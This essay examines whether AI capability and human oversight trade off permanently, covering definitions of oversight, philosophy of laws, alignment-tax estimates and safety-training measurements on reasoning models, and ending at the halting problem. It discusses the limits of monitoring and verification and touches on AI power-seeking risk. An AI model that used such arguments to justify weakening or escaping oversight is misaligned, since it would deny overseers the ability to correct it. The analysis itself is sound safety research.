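# Trade-offs between AI capability and oversight: lawlike constraints or shifting tendencies?

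## What it means for capability and oversight to trade off

Overseeing an AI system means knowing what it is doing and being able to step in when something goes wrong. Oversight trades off against capability, the system's ability to get tasks done, when getting more of one means giving up some of the other. People who work on AI safety often speak as if a smarter system must be harder to supervise and supervision must slow it down. Whether this is true of every possible system or only those of the last few years matters a good deal in practice. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the OECD's AI principles all use the language of human oversight. Rules like these will always reduce performance if the trade-off is permanent, but research could reduce or eliminate that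 loss if it comes from today's methods.

### Capability, autonomy and oversight

Capability means how well a system does the tasks people give it, measured by its success on them within stated limits on computing time and retries. The definition includes these limits because on many tasks enough of either will raise the score.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. It is a design choice, separate from capability. A strong chess program has no autonomy if its owner confirms every move, while a thermostat has a lot of autonomy and very little capability. A company can run the same language model with or without approval at each step.

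Oversight means that people, or tools acting for them, find out what a system does and why, and can correct or stop it. This definition combines knowing and intervening, which some writers separate. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the event and for the policy and governance above daily operations, where people detect failures, repair the damage and create incentives to avoid more. They draw partly on research about company boards, in which control includes the power to start or end an action directly, while oversight means watching others act. They call the two together "supervision", which is closer to the definition used here because it includes the power to stop a system.

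This definition leaves out direct control, which means steering every action by hand or building limits into a machine so that nobody has to watch it. A car's fuel injection, one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, runs too fast for any person to monitor, so engineers keep it safe by fixing its limits in advance. It has tight control and hardly any oversight. Banks rely more on oversight than on control when they find a fraudulent payment afterwards and reverse it. Oversight that is meant to prevent failures, and not just record them, needs some form of control, such as a stop button.

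Oversight does not work without detection. A person who clicks "approve" on decisions a machine has already made provides only what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer" of human oversight. For cases where nothing better exists, they suggest a simple score that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a monitor sees 90% of a system's actions and recognises 80% of the faults among them, and the operators correct half of those in time. The score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so this arrangement corrects 36% of all faults in time. The person clicking "approve" has 100% coverage but near-zero detection, so the score is near zero.

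Where the system ends is also partly a matter of choice. In another of their examples, a factory line has a human quality inspector, and a manager can treat her as an outsider who oversees the line or as part of a larger system. The same inspections count as slowing the line down if she is an outsider, but as raising the share of good products shipped if she is part of the system.

### Three claims that people run together

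The claim that capable systems are harder to oversee is a comparison between systems. To test it, one would give a weak system and a strong one the same checker (the person, program or model that judges another system's work), tools and budget, and see whether the checker misses a larger share of the strong system's faults. People usually expect this because they think the checker will understand less of the strong system's work. Something similar already happens with code. Manheim and Homewood hold that real-time oversight of a language model's changes to a complex program isn't meaningful, because even the program's developers often don't understand what a change will do. But their example only partly supports the claim. The difficulty they describe comes from the complexity of the software and would exist even if a person had written the change, and they add that developers can still test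 the code or formally prove properties of it.

Whether capability and oversight trade off can also depend on how we count missed faults. Suppose a weak system makes 100 faults in 1,000 tasks and its checker catches 90% of them, so 10 slip through. A stronger system makes 20 faults and the same checker catches 60%, so 8 slip through. The stronger system is harder to oversee if we measure the share of faults missed, but slightly fewer of its faults get past the checker.

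The claim that oversight lowers performance compares the same system with and without oversight. Performance might drop because the system has to wait for approvals, because a monitor uses computing power, or because the system can't use methods that the monitor can't follow. People often count these losses as part of the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance of making a system behave as intended. But a checker who catches mistakes before delivery can also raise the success rate, so it isn't obvious in advance whether oversight will lower or raise performance.

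In the claim "autonomy leaves less room for oversight", the system and its capability stay the same, and only how often a person has to approve something varies. The claim is true by definition if oversight means only approving each step, because autonomy is then the absence of oversight. Under the broader definition it is a question of fact, because a system can act all day without approvals while people read its logs, respond to alarms and reverse its errors. Speed matters a lot because, as Manheim and Homewood note, human intervention in real time fails if harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react. But speed is different from capability, since the fuel injector is very fast and very simple.

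Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others. If a company adds an approval step to its coding assistant and the assistant then finishes 10% fewer tasks, the company has measured how much that step reduces the assistant's output, but it has learned nothing about whether a stronger model would be harder to check. An argument that moves from "very capable" to "so people will let it run on its own" to "so nobody will be able to supervise it" needs separate evidence for each step.

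### A frontier that moves

The frontier is the set of best available combinations of two goods, where getting more of one requires giving up some of the other. A trade-off can be real and still not last, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that in some year developers can choose between a cautious design, which scores 60 capability points and lets checkers catch 90% of faults, and a bolder design, which scores 80 points and lets them catch 60%. Nobody knows how to do better on both. Developers who switch from the cautious design to the bolder one gain 20 points of capability but lose 30 percentage points of detection, whatever their intentions. The next year, somebody invents a method that scores 80 points and lets checkers catch 90% of faults. Both old designs are now obsolete, because the new method matches the cautious design on detection and the bolder one on capability.

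Suppose, however, that pushing the new method to 95 points brings detection down to 70%. Developers would still have to choose between capability and detection, though with better options than they had a year earlier. In the first year, it was true that no available design combined 80 points with 90% detection, but it would have been wrong to conclude that none ever would.

The picture also shows which evidence to distrust. A team whose system scores 60 points with 60% of faults caught is inside the frontier. It could improve either measure without worsening the other by copying an existing design, so its poor results are not evidence of a trade-off. Comparisons across years can hide a real trade-off. Anyone who compared the old cautious design (60 points, 90%) with the new method (80 points, 90%) would see capability rise with no loss of oversight, and might wrongly conclude that there had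 never been a trade-off.

A lawlike constraint would go further than a frontier: it would mean that some combinations of capability and oversight are ones no method will ever achieve. The frontier could keep moving under such a constraint, and could still be far from it. For example, a proof that no method can score 100 points while catching 100% of faults would not rule out a method that scores 99 points and catches 99%.

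### Laws, and laws with conditions

Philosophers of science have long tried to say what separates a law from a regularity that merely happens to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives a well-known pair of examples: all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter, and so are all uranium spheres. Both statements are presumably true, but uranium's critical mass guarantees that no uranium sphere will ever be that large, while nothing comparable prevents someone with enough gold from building a gold one.

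The philosopher Nelson Goodman made "lawlike" the standard term for a statement that would be a law if it were true. He thought that only lawlike statements gain support from their instances. Critics responded with cases that challenge this claim. Suppose there are a hundred men in a room, and the first fifty checked are all third sons. It is reasonable to expect a little more strongly that the next man is a third son too, though nobody thinks there is a law about the room. A run of similar results can justify a prediction about the next similar case without showing that the pattern is lawlike.

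A variant of the gold example is closer to the situation in AI. Perhaps there are no gold spheres more than a thousand miles across because the universe contains so little gold. That regularity has a cause, so it isn't a coincidence, but it isn't a law either, because the universe could have contained more gold. A regularity about AI systems could easily be similar. It could be steady and have an explanation but still depend on the methods, chips and training data that happen to exist, and researchers keep adding new methods, while the supply of gold doesn't grow.

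Philosophers disagree about what makes something a law. David Lewis tied laws to the simplest and most informative summary of all the facts, David Armstrong tied them to a special relation between properties, and Bas van Fraassen denies that there are any laws. We can ask which changes a given regularity would survive without settling this dispute.

Outside fundamental physics, few generalisations hold without exception. Smoking causes cancer "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*), so one smoker who never gets cancer doesn't refute the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. On the comparative reading, everything else stays fixed. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood means a higher chance of an accident, for the same driver on the same road. On the exclusive reading, disturbing factors are absent.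 For example, planets have elliptical orbits, provided that no force except the sun's pull is large enough to matter.

As a comparative claim, "capable systems are harder to oversee" means that they are harder to oversee for a fixed checker with fixed tools. That could be true even if oversight improves every year, because the tools change. Two people can disagree about the claim when one is thinking of a fixed checker and the other of how oversight has changed over time.

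The exclusive reading has a well-known problem. The generalisation is false without a hedge, since exceptions exist, but an open-ended hedge ("unless something interferes") risks making it empty, since any exception counts as interference. The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example of someone who boasts of being able to run a four-minute mile and, after each failure, adds a condition, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". The runner hasn't claimed anything, and neither has a person who says that strong models can't be open to inspection but dismisses each counterexample as a special case. The safest solution is to list the conditions beforehand, but that isn't always possible ("birds can fly" has no finite list of exceptions). Lange's answer for such cases is that the people in a discipline share an understanding of which interferences count. A field as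 young as AI oversight probably doesn't have one yet.

### Tendencies and invariance

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill proposed a different remedy, which was to make causal laws "affirmative of tendencies only, and not of actual results". An upward force of one ton won't lift a three-ton body, but it still has its full effect. The body weighs a ton less on a scale, and a further upward force of just over two tons will lift it. Similarly, a balloon tends to fall like everything else, but the air holds it up. Someone who followed Mill could say that capability always tends to weaken oversight, even in years when better tools more than make up for it.

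Nancy Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1980), raised the same problem for physics. Laws hedged with "other things being equal" are false if read literally as descriptions. For example, Newton's formula for gravity gives the wrong total force between two bodies that also carry electric charge. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on such laws, she argued that scientists can use what a factor does in ideal conditions to explain what happens in messier conditions only if the factor has a fixed capacity that it keeps across situations.

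That "only if" is the crux for AI, because capability's effect on oversight may be the same for every design or may depend on how engineers build the system. John Earman and John Roberts raised a related objection to tendencies in general, that citing a tendency which may or may not prevail doesn't explain what actually happened. Defenders can reply that physics has a rule for adding forces, so one can work out what each contributes. It isn't clear that any such rule exists for combining the effects of a model's capability and a new monitoring tool. In ordinary English, "tendency" has a looser meaning than Mill's. It is a regularity that is real in the cases observed but can weaken, vanish or reverse when technology or design changes. The ordinary sense is safer for most of what researchers can measure in AI systems.

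James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, asks how far a relationship would continue to hold under interventions, rather than whether it is a law or an accident. An intervention on X changes X from outside, in a way that ensures Y changes only if the change in X causes it to. His example is a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts storms. If a random number generator picks a high or low reading and someone drives a nail through the dial to hold the needle there, the needle no longer predicts storms.

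Strong models could tend to have weak oversight even if capability does not itself weaken oversight. Suppose the companies with the strongest models are also in the greatest hurry, and hurried companies spend little on monitoring. Haste would then explain the correlation, and making an unhurried company's model more capable would leave its oversight as good as before.

Invariance comes in degrees. An equation for how a plant grows with water and fertiliser can be useful even if it holds only over a certain range of both. A relationship can also depend on background conditions that it doesn't mention. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, so that having dark skin leads to illiteracy. The causal link is real in that society, but it would disappear in one that schooled everybody. For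 claims about AI, the technology of the day is one of these background conditions.

### Four grades of claim

Lange's account of laws suggests a way to order claims about capability and oversight. He ranks truths by the suppositions under which they would stay true. Truths of logic hold whatever we suppose, and physical laws hold under any supposition consistent with physics. Lower-ranked generalisations survive only some changes. Four grades are enough for claims about capability and oversight, and a small invented office can illustrate each grade.

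The strongest grade is a theorem, which holds for every system that meets its assumptions, whatever the technology. Suppose a system writes 1,000 reports, and one contains a fault that can be found only by reading that report. A reviewer who reads 200 reports, picked at random, has a 20% chance of finding it. If ten reports were faulty, her chance of finding at least one would be about 89%. Impossibility results, which prove that no system can have certain exactly defined properties together, also belong to this grade. No experiment can overturn a theorem. Someone might find a mistake in the proof, but a more likely error is claiming that the theorem applies when it doesn't. If a program can scan all 1,000 reports for the fault, the 20% calculation is still correct, but it no longer limits oversight because reading isn't the only way to find the fault.

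The next kind of limit holds under stated physical or economic conditions. If a reviewer can read 200 reports a day and the system writes 1,000, reading them all takes at least five reviewers. The rule about harm that arrives faster than a person can react is also a limit of this kind. The conditions have to be stated beforehand, or the claim becomes like that of Lange's runner. A system that met every condition and still exceeded the limit would refute it. Perhaps more often, the limit will stop applying because a condition no longer holds. Human reaction times won't change much, but the price of checking a report could halve in a year.

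A regularity that has survived changes of technology is weaker, because nobody has derived it from anything. Suppose reviewers had always missed a larger share of the faults in longer reports, whether typists, office software or language models produced them. The strength of this evidence would depend more on the variety of cases than on their number. Mill complained that people trust the mass of their experience, when further cases of the same kind add nothing once the basic observation is secure. By his standard, ten models built the same way provide little more evidence than one, while a single model built on different principles adds a great deal. Overturning such a regularity takes a design that breaks it and that other people can reproduce, not just one anomalous result. The regularity then holds only for the older designs.

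The weakest grade of claim describes a pattern seen in one generation of systems. A careful experiment doesn't by itself raise a claim above this grade, because a randomised trial strongly confirms a relationship only for the population that supplied the sample, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *ceteris paribus* laws notes. For AI, that population is usually a handful of models from a year or two. The next generation, or a rival design already on sale, can overturn the pattern. It's still worth knowing, since people who deploy this year's models have to choose from the frontier as it stands.

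A single argument can combine claims of different strength. Someone in the invented office might argue that the system now writes so many reports that overseeing it is mathematically impossible. The sampling arithmetic in that argument is a theorem, the reviewers' reading speed is a condition, and the assumption that no program can do the scanning may be only a pattern among this year's programs. Even if the mathematics is correct, the conclusion is only as secure as that last assumption.

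## Why a constraint can cost performance, and when it does

Suppose a company may build any AI system it likes, and a new law then limits it to systems that people can oversee. The best system it may still build can't be better than the best one it could have built before, because every system on the shorter list was already on the longer one. This is the most general argument that oversight must cost performance. Write D for the set of all possible designs, A for the overseeable designs among them, and f(d) for how well design d performs. Then

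max f(d) for d in A ≤ max f(d) for d in D.

The best design in A is also in D, so the maximum over D is at least as high as the maximum over A. This result is a theorem, the strongest of the four grades of claim, and it isn't specific to AI. For example, if a cook may use butter or leave it out, banning butter can't improve the best dish the cook can make.

The theorem requires that both sides use the same score and that A is part of D. The second condition can easily fail. Suppose D contains only systems that run on their own. A system that works with a human reviewer isn't in D, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it may well do better than the systems in D. The theorem applies again if we add such pairs to D, but then the best design in D may include a reviewer, in which case oversight doesn't reduce performance.

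### Dials, and goals without a ceiling

A more concrete version of the argument, which has circulated among AI safety researchers since 2021, is that every plan for building advanced AI will involve choices about how much capability to give up for safety. Testing before release finds faults, but takes staff and computing power away from building the next system. Keeping a person in the loop slows a system down and rules out plans that the person can't understand. Giving a system money, extra computers and unfiltered internet access makes it more capable, but makes its failures harder to undo. A system that follows laws and customs very cautiously will pass up some actions that would have worked well.

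Some testing also helps capability, because the team learns what isn't working. Suppose a team has 100 working weeks, and its system turns out most capable if the team spends 20 of them on testing. More testing improves both safety and capability up to that point, but from the 21st week on it improves safety and reduces capability. This is a small example of the theorem, since no other amount of testing can beat the amount that is best for capability. If capability changes smoothly with testing, the first few extra weeks reduce it very little, because the curve is nearly flat around its top.

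A list of dials that trade safety against capability doesn't prove that every plan must have at least one. Proving that would take a further argument. Computer scientists trying to prove that something is impossible often alternate between working on the proof and trying to build a counterexample, because the reason one attempt fails may apply to all of them. Here, a counterexample would be a plan for which people who care about safety and people who care about capability would choose the same setting for each dial. Nobody has shown that such a plan can't exist, and the terms are probably still too vague for a proof.

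A bolder version is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, another agent achieves even more of it unsafely. Its proponent called this probably true under fairly weak assumptions but didn't offer a proof. The claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that the safe agent can't do better and so allows a tie. Ties are easy to find when a goal can be fully achieved. If the task is to sort a list of names, for example, no agent can do better than a safe program that sorts it correctly. The claim is more plausible for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, where an agent that ignores side effects can nearly always gain more.

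Ties also occur when the constraint excludes nothing useful. Perhaps almost every agent below some level of capability is safe, so that a ban on unsafe agents has no effect there and reduces performance only above that level. The loss is zero exactly when at least one of the best designs satisfies the constraint, but we can't use the theorem to find out whether one does.

### The best design and the design somebody finds

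The theorem compares the best possible systems, which no developer has. Suppose the best possible design scores 100 and the best design that can be overseen scores 95, so requiring oversight lowers the best possible score by 5 points. A developer working without oversight never learns why the system fails on certain tasks and gets stuck at 85. With feedback from oversight, the same developer finds and fixes the faults and reaches 92. Oversight has raised this developer's score by 7 points without contradicting the theorem.

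How long this lasts depends on how close developers are to the limits. If methods improve until developers reach 97 without oversight, then oversight lowers their score by at least 2 points, however good its feedback is, because no overseeable design scores above 95. So the argument is stronger in a mature field than in a young one, other things equal. But better tools can let people oversee more designs, which could raise the best overseeable score from 95 to 99.

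The developer who reached 92 is also tempted to switch the monitoring off at the end, because that might free enough computing power to raise the score to 93. Oversight added 7 points during development, but a company that looks only at the last step will see only the 1 point it loses by keeping the monitoring on.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax covers the burden of oversight and of other alignment work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. At one extreme there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, people must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax* page, the actual tax probably falls between these extremes. The EA Forum page on the term credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses. People can find ways to accept the tax, for instance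 by getting competitors to accept it together, or reduce it with better methods.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike (2022) separates three meanings of "alignment tax". A performance tax means the aligned model does worse at something than an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and human feedback that go into aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one.

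Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months the first time. Later it took about three, without any new idea, because the team could reuse data and code. But Leike warned that the same techniques won't keep working indefinitely as models become more capable. Once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI-assisted evaluation, and building it could make the alignment work take longer again.

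Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in computing power. If an aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to regain the old score, the tax is T%. The extra computation can go to "best-of-n", which means running the model n times and keeping the best answer. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplied 4 by 10% and got 40%. The correct figure is 30%, because out of 100 tasks, 90 need one run and 10 need four, which makes 130 runs instead of 100. One limitation of the measure is that the tax is infinite if no amount of extra computation restores the old score.

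The second example shows how much the total safety tax depends on which tasks it applies to. An EA Forum post, *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, proposes keeping expensive safeguards for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much and the rest cost the same, the overall tax is only 9%. But a person or program has to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. This sorting adds some cost to every task, and any dangerous task it misses gets no extra protection.

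The tax people can tolerate depends on how the AI is used. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. He thought a much higher tax would be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

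*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 essay, argues that the tax can be negative because some alignment methods make models more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies that care little about alignment use RLHF anyway because customers like the results. A commenter replied that the tax can't fall below zero, because a developer could use RLHF without asking the raters to prefer harmless answers, and the resulting model would probably be at least as capable.

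They are using different baselines, and can both be right. The tax can be negative relative to the raw pretrained model, but not relative to the best model that the same methods could produce without the safety requirement, because a shorter list of possible systems can't contain a better best one. Some definitions hide this difference. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, compares a model's reasoning before and after that training and counts a fall as the tax but a rise as no tax, so results on this definition would never include a negative number.

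Another commenter raised a more serious objection to the essay's optimism. Alignment work could make AI more useful on average and still leave the nearest dangerous system easier to build than the nearest safe one. In that case, the tax that matters most would still be positive.

### A tax that depends on how capable the technology is

The theorem doesn't require the tax to stay constant as capability grows. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems stay solved as capability grows. For example, builders can use the same fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings. If a solution takes 20 units of work, the tax is 20% when the field has done 100 units of capability work and 2% when it has done 1,000. Computer security needs continuing work because new infrastructure keeps giving attackers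 new openings. Many problems probably combine the two patterns, with a peak in safety work while people search for the main solution and a lower, continuing amount afterwards.

This "tax" is the investment needed to stay safe, which is different from a lower test score. A safe system could require a great deal of research and still perform as well as any other.

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the safety tax to be low at first. He thinks AI systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning would struggle to build an independent power base, and so would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. He expects the tax to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence and to have fallen by the time systems are strongly superintelligent.

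The required tax depends largely on which research AI automates first. It rises if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, and falls if the reverse happens. Cotton-Barratt suspects that capability research will be easier to automate early on, because good measures of success are easier to design for it. He expects this advantage to shrink later, partly because he thinks very strong systems will be competent at the kind of philosophical reasoning that safety work may need. In the comments on the post, Will Aldred gave only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying on a weaker assumption, that such systems would reason well about questions that have empirical answers but that nobody can yet test.

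Cotton-Barratt's case for a low final tax also rests on his belief that there must be some way to build a mind whose design ensures that it does a lot of safe and useful thinking with little oversight. I think this is probably the weakest part of the case if it is meant to support a law, because such a mind could exist and still be less capable than the best unsafe one, or nobody might find it in time. He says that he isn't very confident, and that he would rather be wrong than vague.

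### A geometry of the tax

The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. Robin Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive it from how a model represents concepts internally. At each layer of a neural network, the model's state is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space (the "linear representation hypothesis"), with one direction for safety and one for each capability. Alignment training shifts the state by a small step, and the step's component along each direction is the gain or loss in that quality. The step can't be longer than a fixed budget, B, because developers usually penalise training for moving a model far from where it started.

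The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space the capabilities span. With a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos²α, which is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. A developer who wants to leave the capability unchanged can move only at right angles to it. If B is the largest possible safety gain, this restriction reduces it to B√(1 − τ), which for one capability equals B sin α. At 60 degrees, where the tax rate is 25%, the developer can still get 87% of B without changing the capability.

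The full frontier between the safety gain ΔS and the capability change ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

With B set to 1, the formulas give these values:

| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate | Capability change if the whole step goes towards safety | Safety gain if capability stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
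| 120° | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |

The name "tax rate" is misleading here because squaring removes the sign. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees have the same rate, although a step towards safety raises capability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the paper's own frontier equation, that is true at 180 degrees, where the two directions are opposed, but at 0 degrees the rate is also 1 and safety and capability rise together. The rate measures how strongly the two are linked, but we need the angle to know whether improving one raises or lowers the other. At 120 degrees there is a trade-off over only part of the range, since the first 0.87 of the safety gain requires no loss of capability and the remaining 0.13 lowers capability by half a unit.

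Young also considers how the tax rate changes as models grow. A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so even unrelated concepts have to overlap a little. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so if m′ capabilities are unrelated to safety, their accidental overlap adds about m′/d to the tax rate. With 100 such capabilities, that is roughly 0.10 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. This part of the tax rate shrinks if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions, and stays the same if the two grow in proportion.

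The other part of the tax rate doesn't shrink as models grow, because it comes from overlaps between the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, such as guessing what a reader believes and choosing an emotional framing. Knowledge of advanced chemistry may similarly overlap with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. Young suggests that no amount of scaling or new architecture would separate such pairs. The mathematics doesn't quite establish this, because it defines the irreducible overlap as whatever remains in the limit of a very large model, given the structure of the data. Different training data could leave a different remainder.

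The theorem assumes that networks encode safety as a direction. If they encode it in a more complicated way, the angles don't capture the trade-off. The theorem also covers only small changes to the starting model, and it describes average behaviour, while safety against a determined attacker depends on the worst case. It takes the safety direction as given, so a model could lose little performance by moving in a direction that measures the wrong thing. The theory comes with no experiments. Young points out that several published findings fit it, but doesn't count them as evidence, because any theory that allows everything from a full trade-off to none would fit them too. Researchers could test the theory by measuring the tax on each task across a family of models of different sizes. If the tax fell as models got larger, it would come from accidental overlap, and if it levelled off, it would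 be irreducible.

### What researchers have measured

Nearly all the measurements concern training a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. They show how much performance a model loses under one kind of constraint, but they don't measure whether people can see what the model is doing. The nearest equivalent for oversight is the monitorability tax, the computation or capability that developers give up for a model that is easier to monitor.

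OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, is the classic case. Leike reports that the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. The team removed most of these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the alignment training. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made the model worse on some tests but much more useful to customers, so whether it imposed an "alignment tax" depends on which of these counts as capability.

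In the same year, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that training models to be helpful and harmless could lower or raise their capability, depending on their size. According to the passage from their paper quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability, while large models gained. They attributed this to good behavior being one more skill, which large models can learn without forgetting much. Someone who had tested only small models could have found a consistent, well-supported loss of capability and wrongly predicted the same for larger ones.

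A large tax has since appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, each with 32 billion parameters, for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other, a sample from the SafeChain dataset, contains long chains of thought. The team then measured how often the models answered correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and how often they gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

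| Model | Before safety training: GPQA / harmful answers | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% / 60.4% | 35.4% / 0.8% | 51.5% / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% / 50.7% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 54.5% / 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% / 29.5% | 34.8% / 1.2% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer and much worse at science. The team also ran two mathematics tests on s1.1-32B, whose average over the three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is below the 40.8% that the underlying chat model scored before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced performance less but also improved safety less. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost one percentage point, which is two questions on a test of 198 and could easily be noise. LIMO32B lost 8 points without becoming any safer, so its result isn't a trade-off.

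Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off when a model is trained first on reasoning and then on safety. Their experiment is weak support for calling it unavoidable. All three models come from the same base model, Qwen-32B-instruct. The safety training also included no reasoning problems to maintain the earlier skill, although mixing in old data had restored most of InstructGPT's scores. The experiment does show that this simple recipe substantially reduces reasoning performance.

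Huang and colleagues guessed that DeepSeek32B's loss was small because the SafeChain examples, which another DeepSeek model had written, resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, kept the original wording when the rewrite was too long or included comments about the task, and trained the model on the resulting examples. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and answered safely 38.3% of the time.

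| Safety examples | Reasoning after training on the original wording | Reasoning after training on the model's own wording | Safe answers, original / own wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% / 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% / 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% / 98.4% |

Rewording the R1-ACT data doubled the reasoning score with no change in safety on these tests. The original recipe therefore fell well short of the best available trade-off between safety and reasoning, and more than half of the apparent loss in reasoning came from training on someone else's wording. Rewording the DirectRefusal data recovered 30 of the 39 lost points, but safety fell by about 3 points. Rewording STAR-1 brought little gain. In every case, a reasoning loss of between 9 and 16 points remained.

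Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data and the share of it that was reworded. More data in the original wording moved the model further from its old way of writing and lowered its reasoning scores, while a larger share of reworded data had the opposite effect. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already identify most of what it should refuse, and that much of the usual training does damage without adding safety.

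The reasoning scores need some caution because the tests allowed only 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) for thinking and answer together, which penalises models that think for a long time. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before safety training, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The exact size of the remaining loss in reasoning performance is therefore uncertain, though the comparison between the two wordings used the same tests and limits.

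Other researchers change the training method rather than the data. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), Niu, Xiao and colleagues restrict each safety update to directions that leave general tasks unaffected. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar projection. In Young's geometry, both methods move at right angles to capability, so they achieve the part of the safety gain that doesn't reduce it. Young reports that the first method lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with mathematics and coding as exceptions. Those skills could overlap with safety, or the method could be flawed, and one result isn't enough to tell which.

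*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The evidence it cites is weaker than the definition, because earlier methods reduced the loss, though "a slight drawback still exists". The definition presents a tendency as a law without proof, and the gains that Bai and colleagues found in large models contradict it.

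These reasoning results don't establish whether the loss shrinks as models get larger. Training on DirectRefusal lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 39 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 31, which looks like the shrinking tax that Young predicts for accidental overlap. But the two teams used different tests and different limits on answer length, and these differences could account for the whole gap. Finding out would require training several sizes of the same model on the same data and giving them all the same tests.

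## What undecidability proves about verifying AI systems

A proof could show that an alignment tax is permanent, which measurements can't do because a later method may remove the tax. The most often cited proofs come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer at all. They concern verification, which means establishing with certainty, before a system runs, that it will never do some forbidden thing. Verification is the most demanding form of oversight, stricter than testing a system, reading its logs or stopping it when something goes wrong.

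### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that only prints "hello" will finish, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number will run forever. The halting problem is to write a checker that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such checker can exist.

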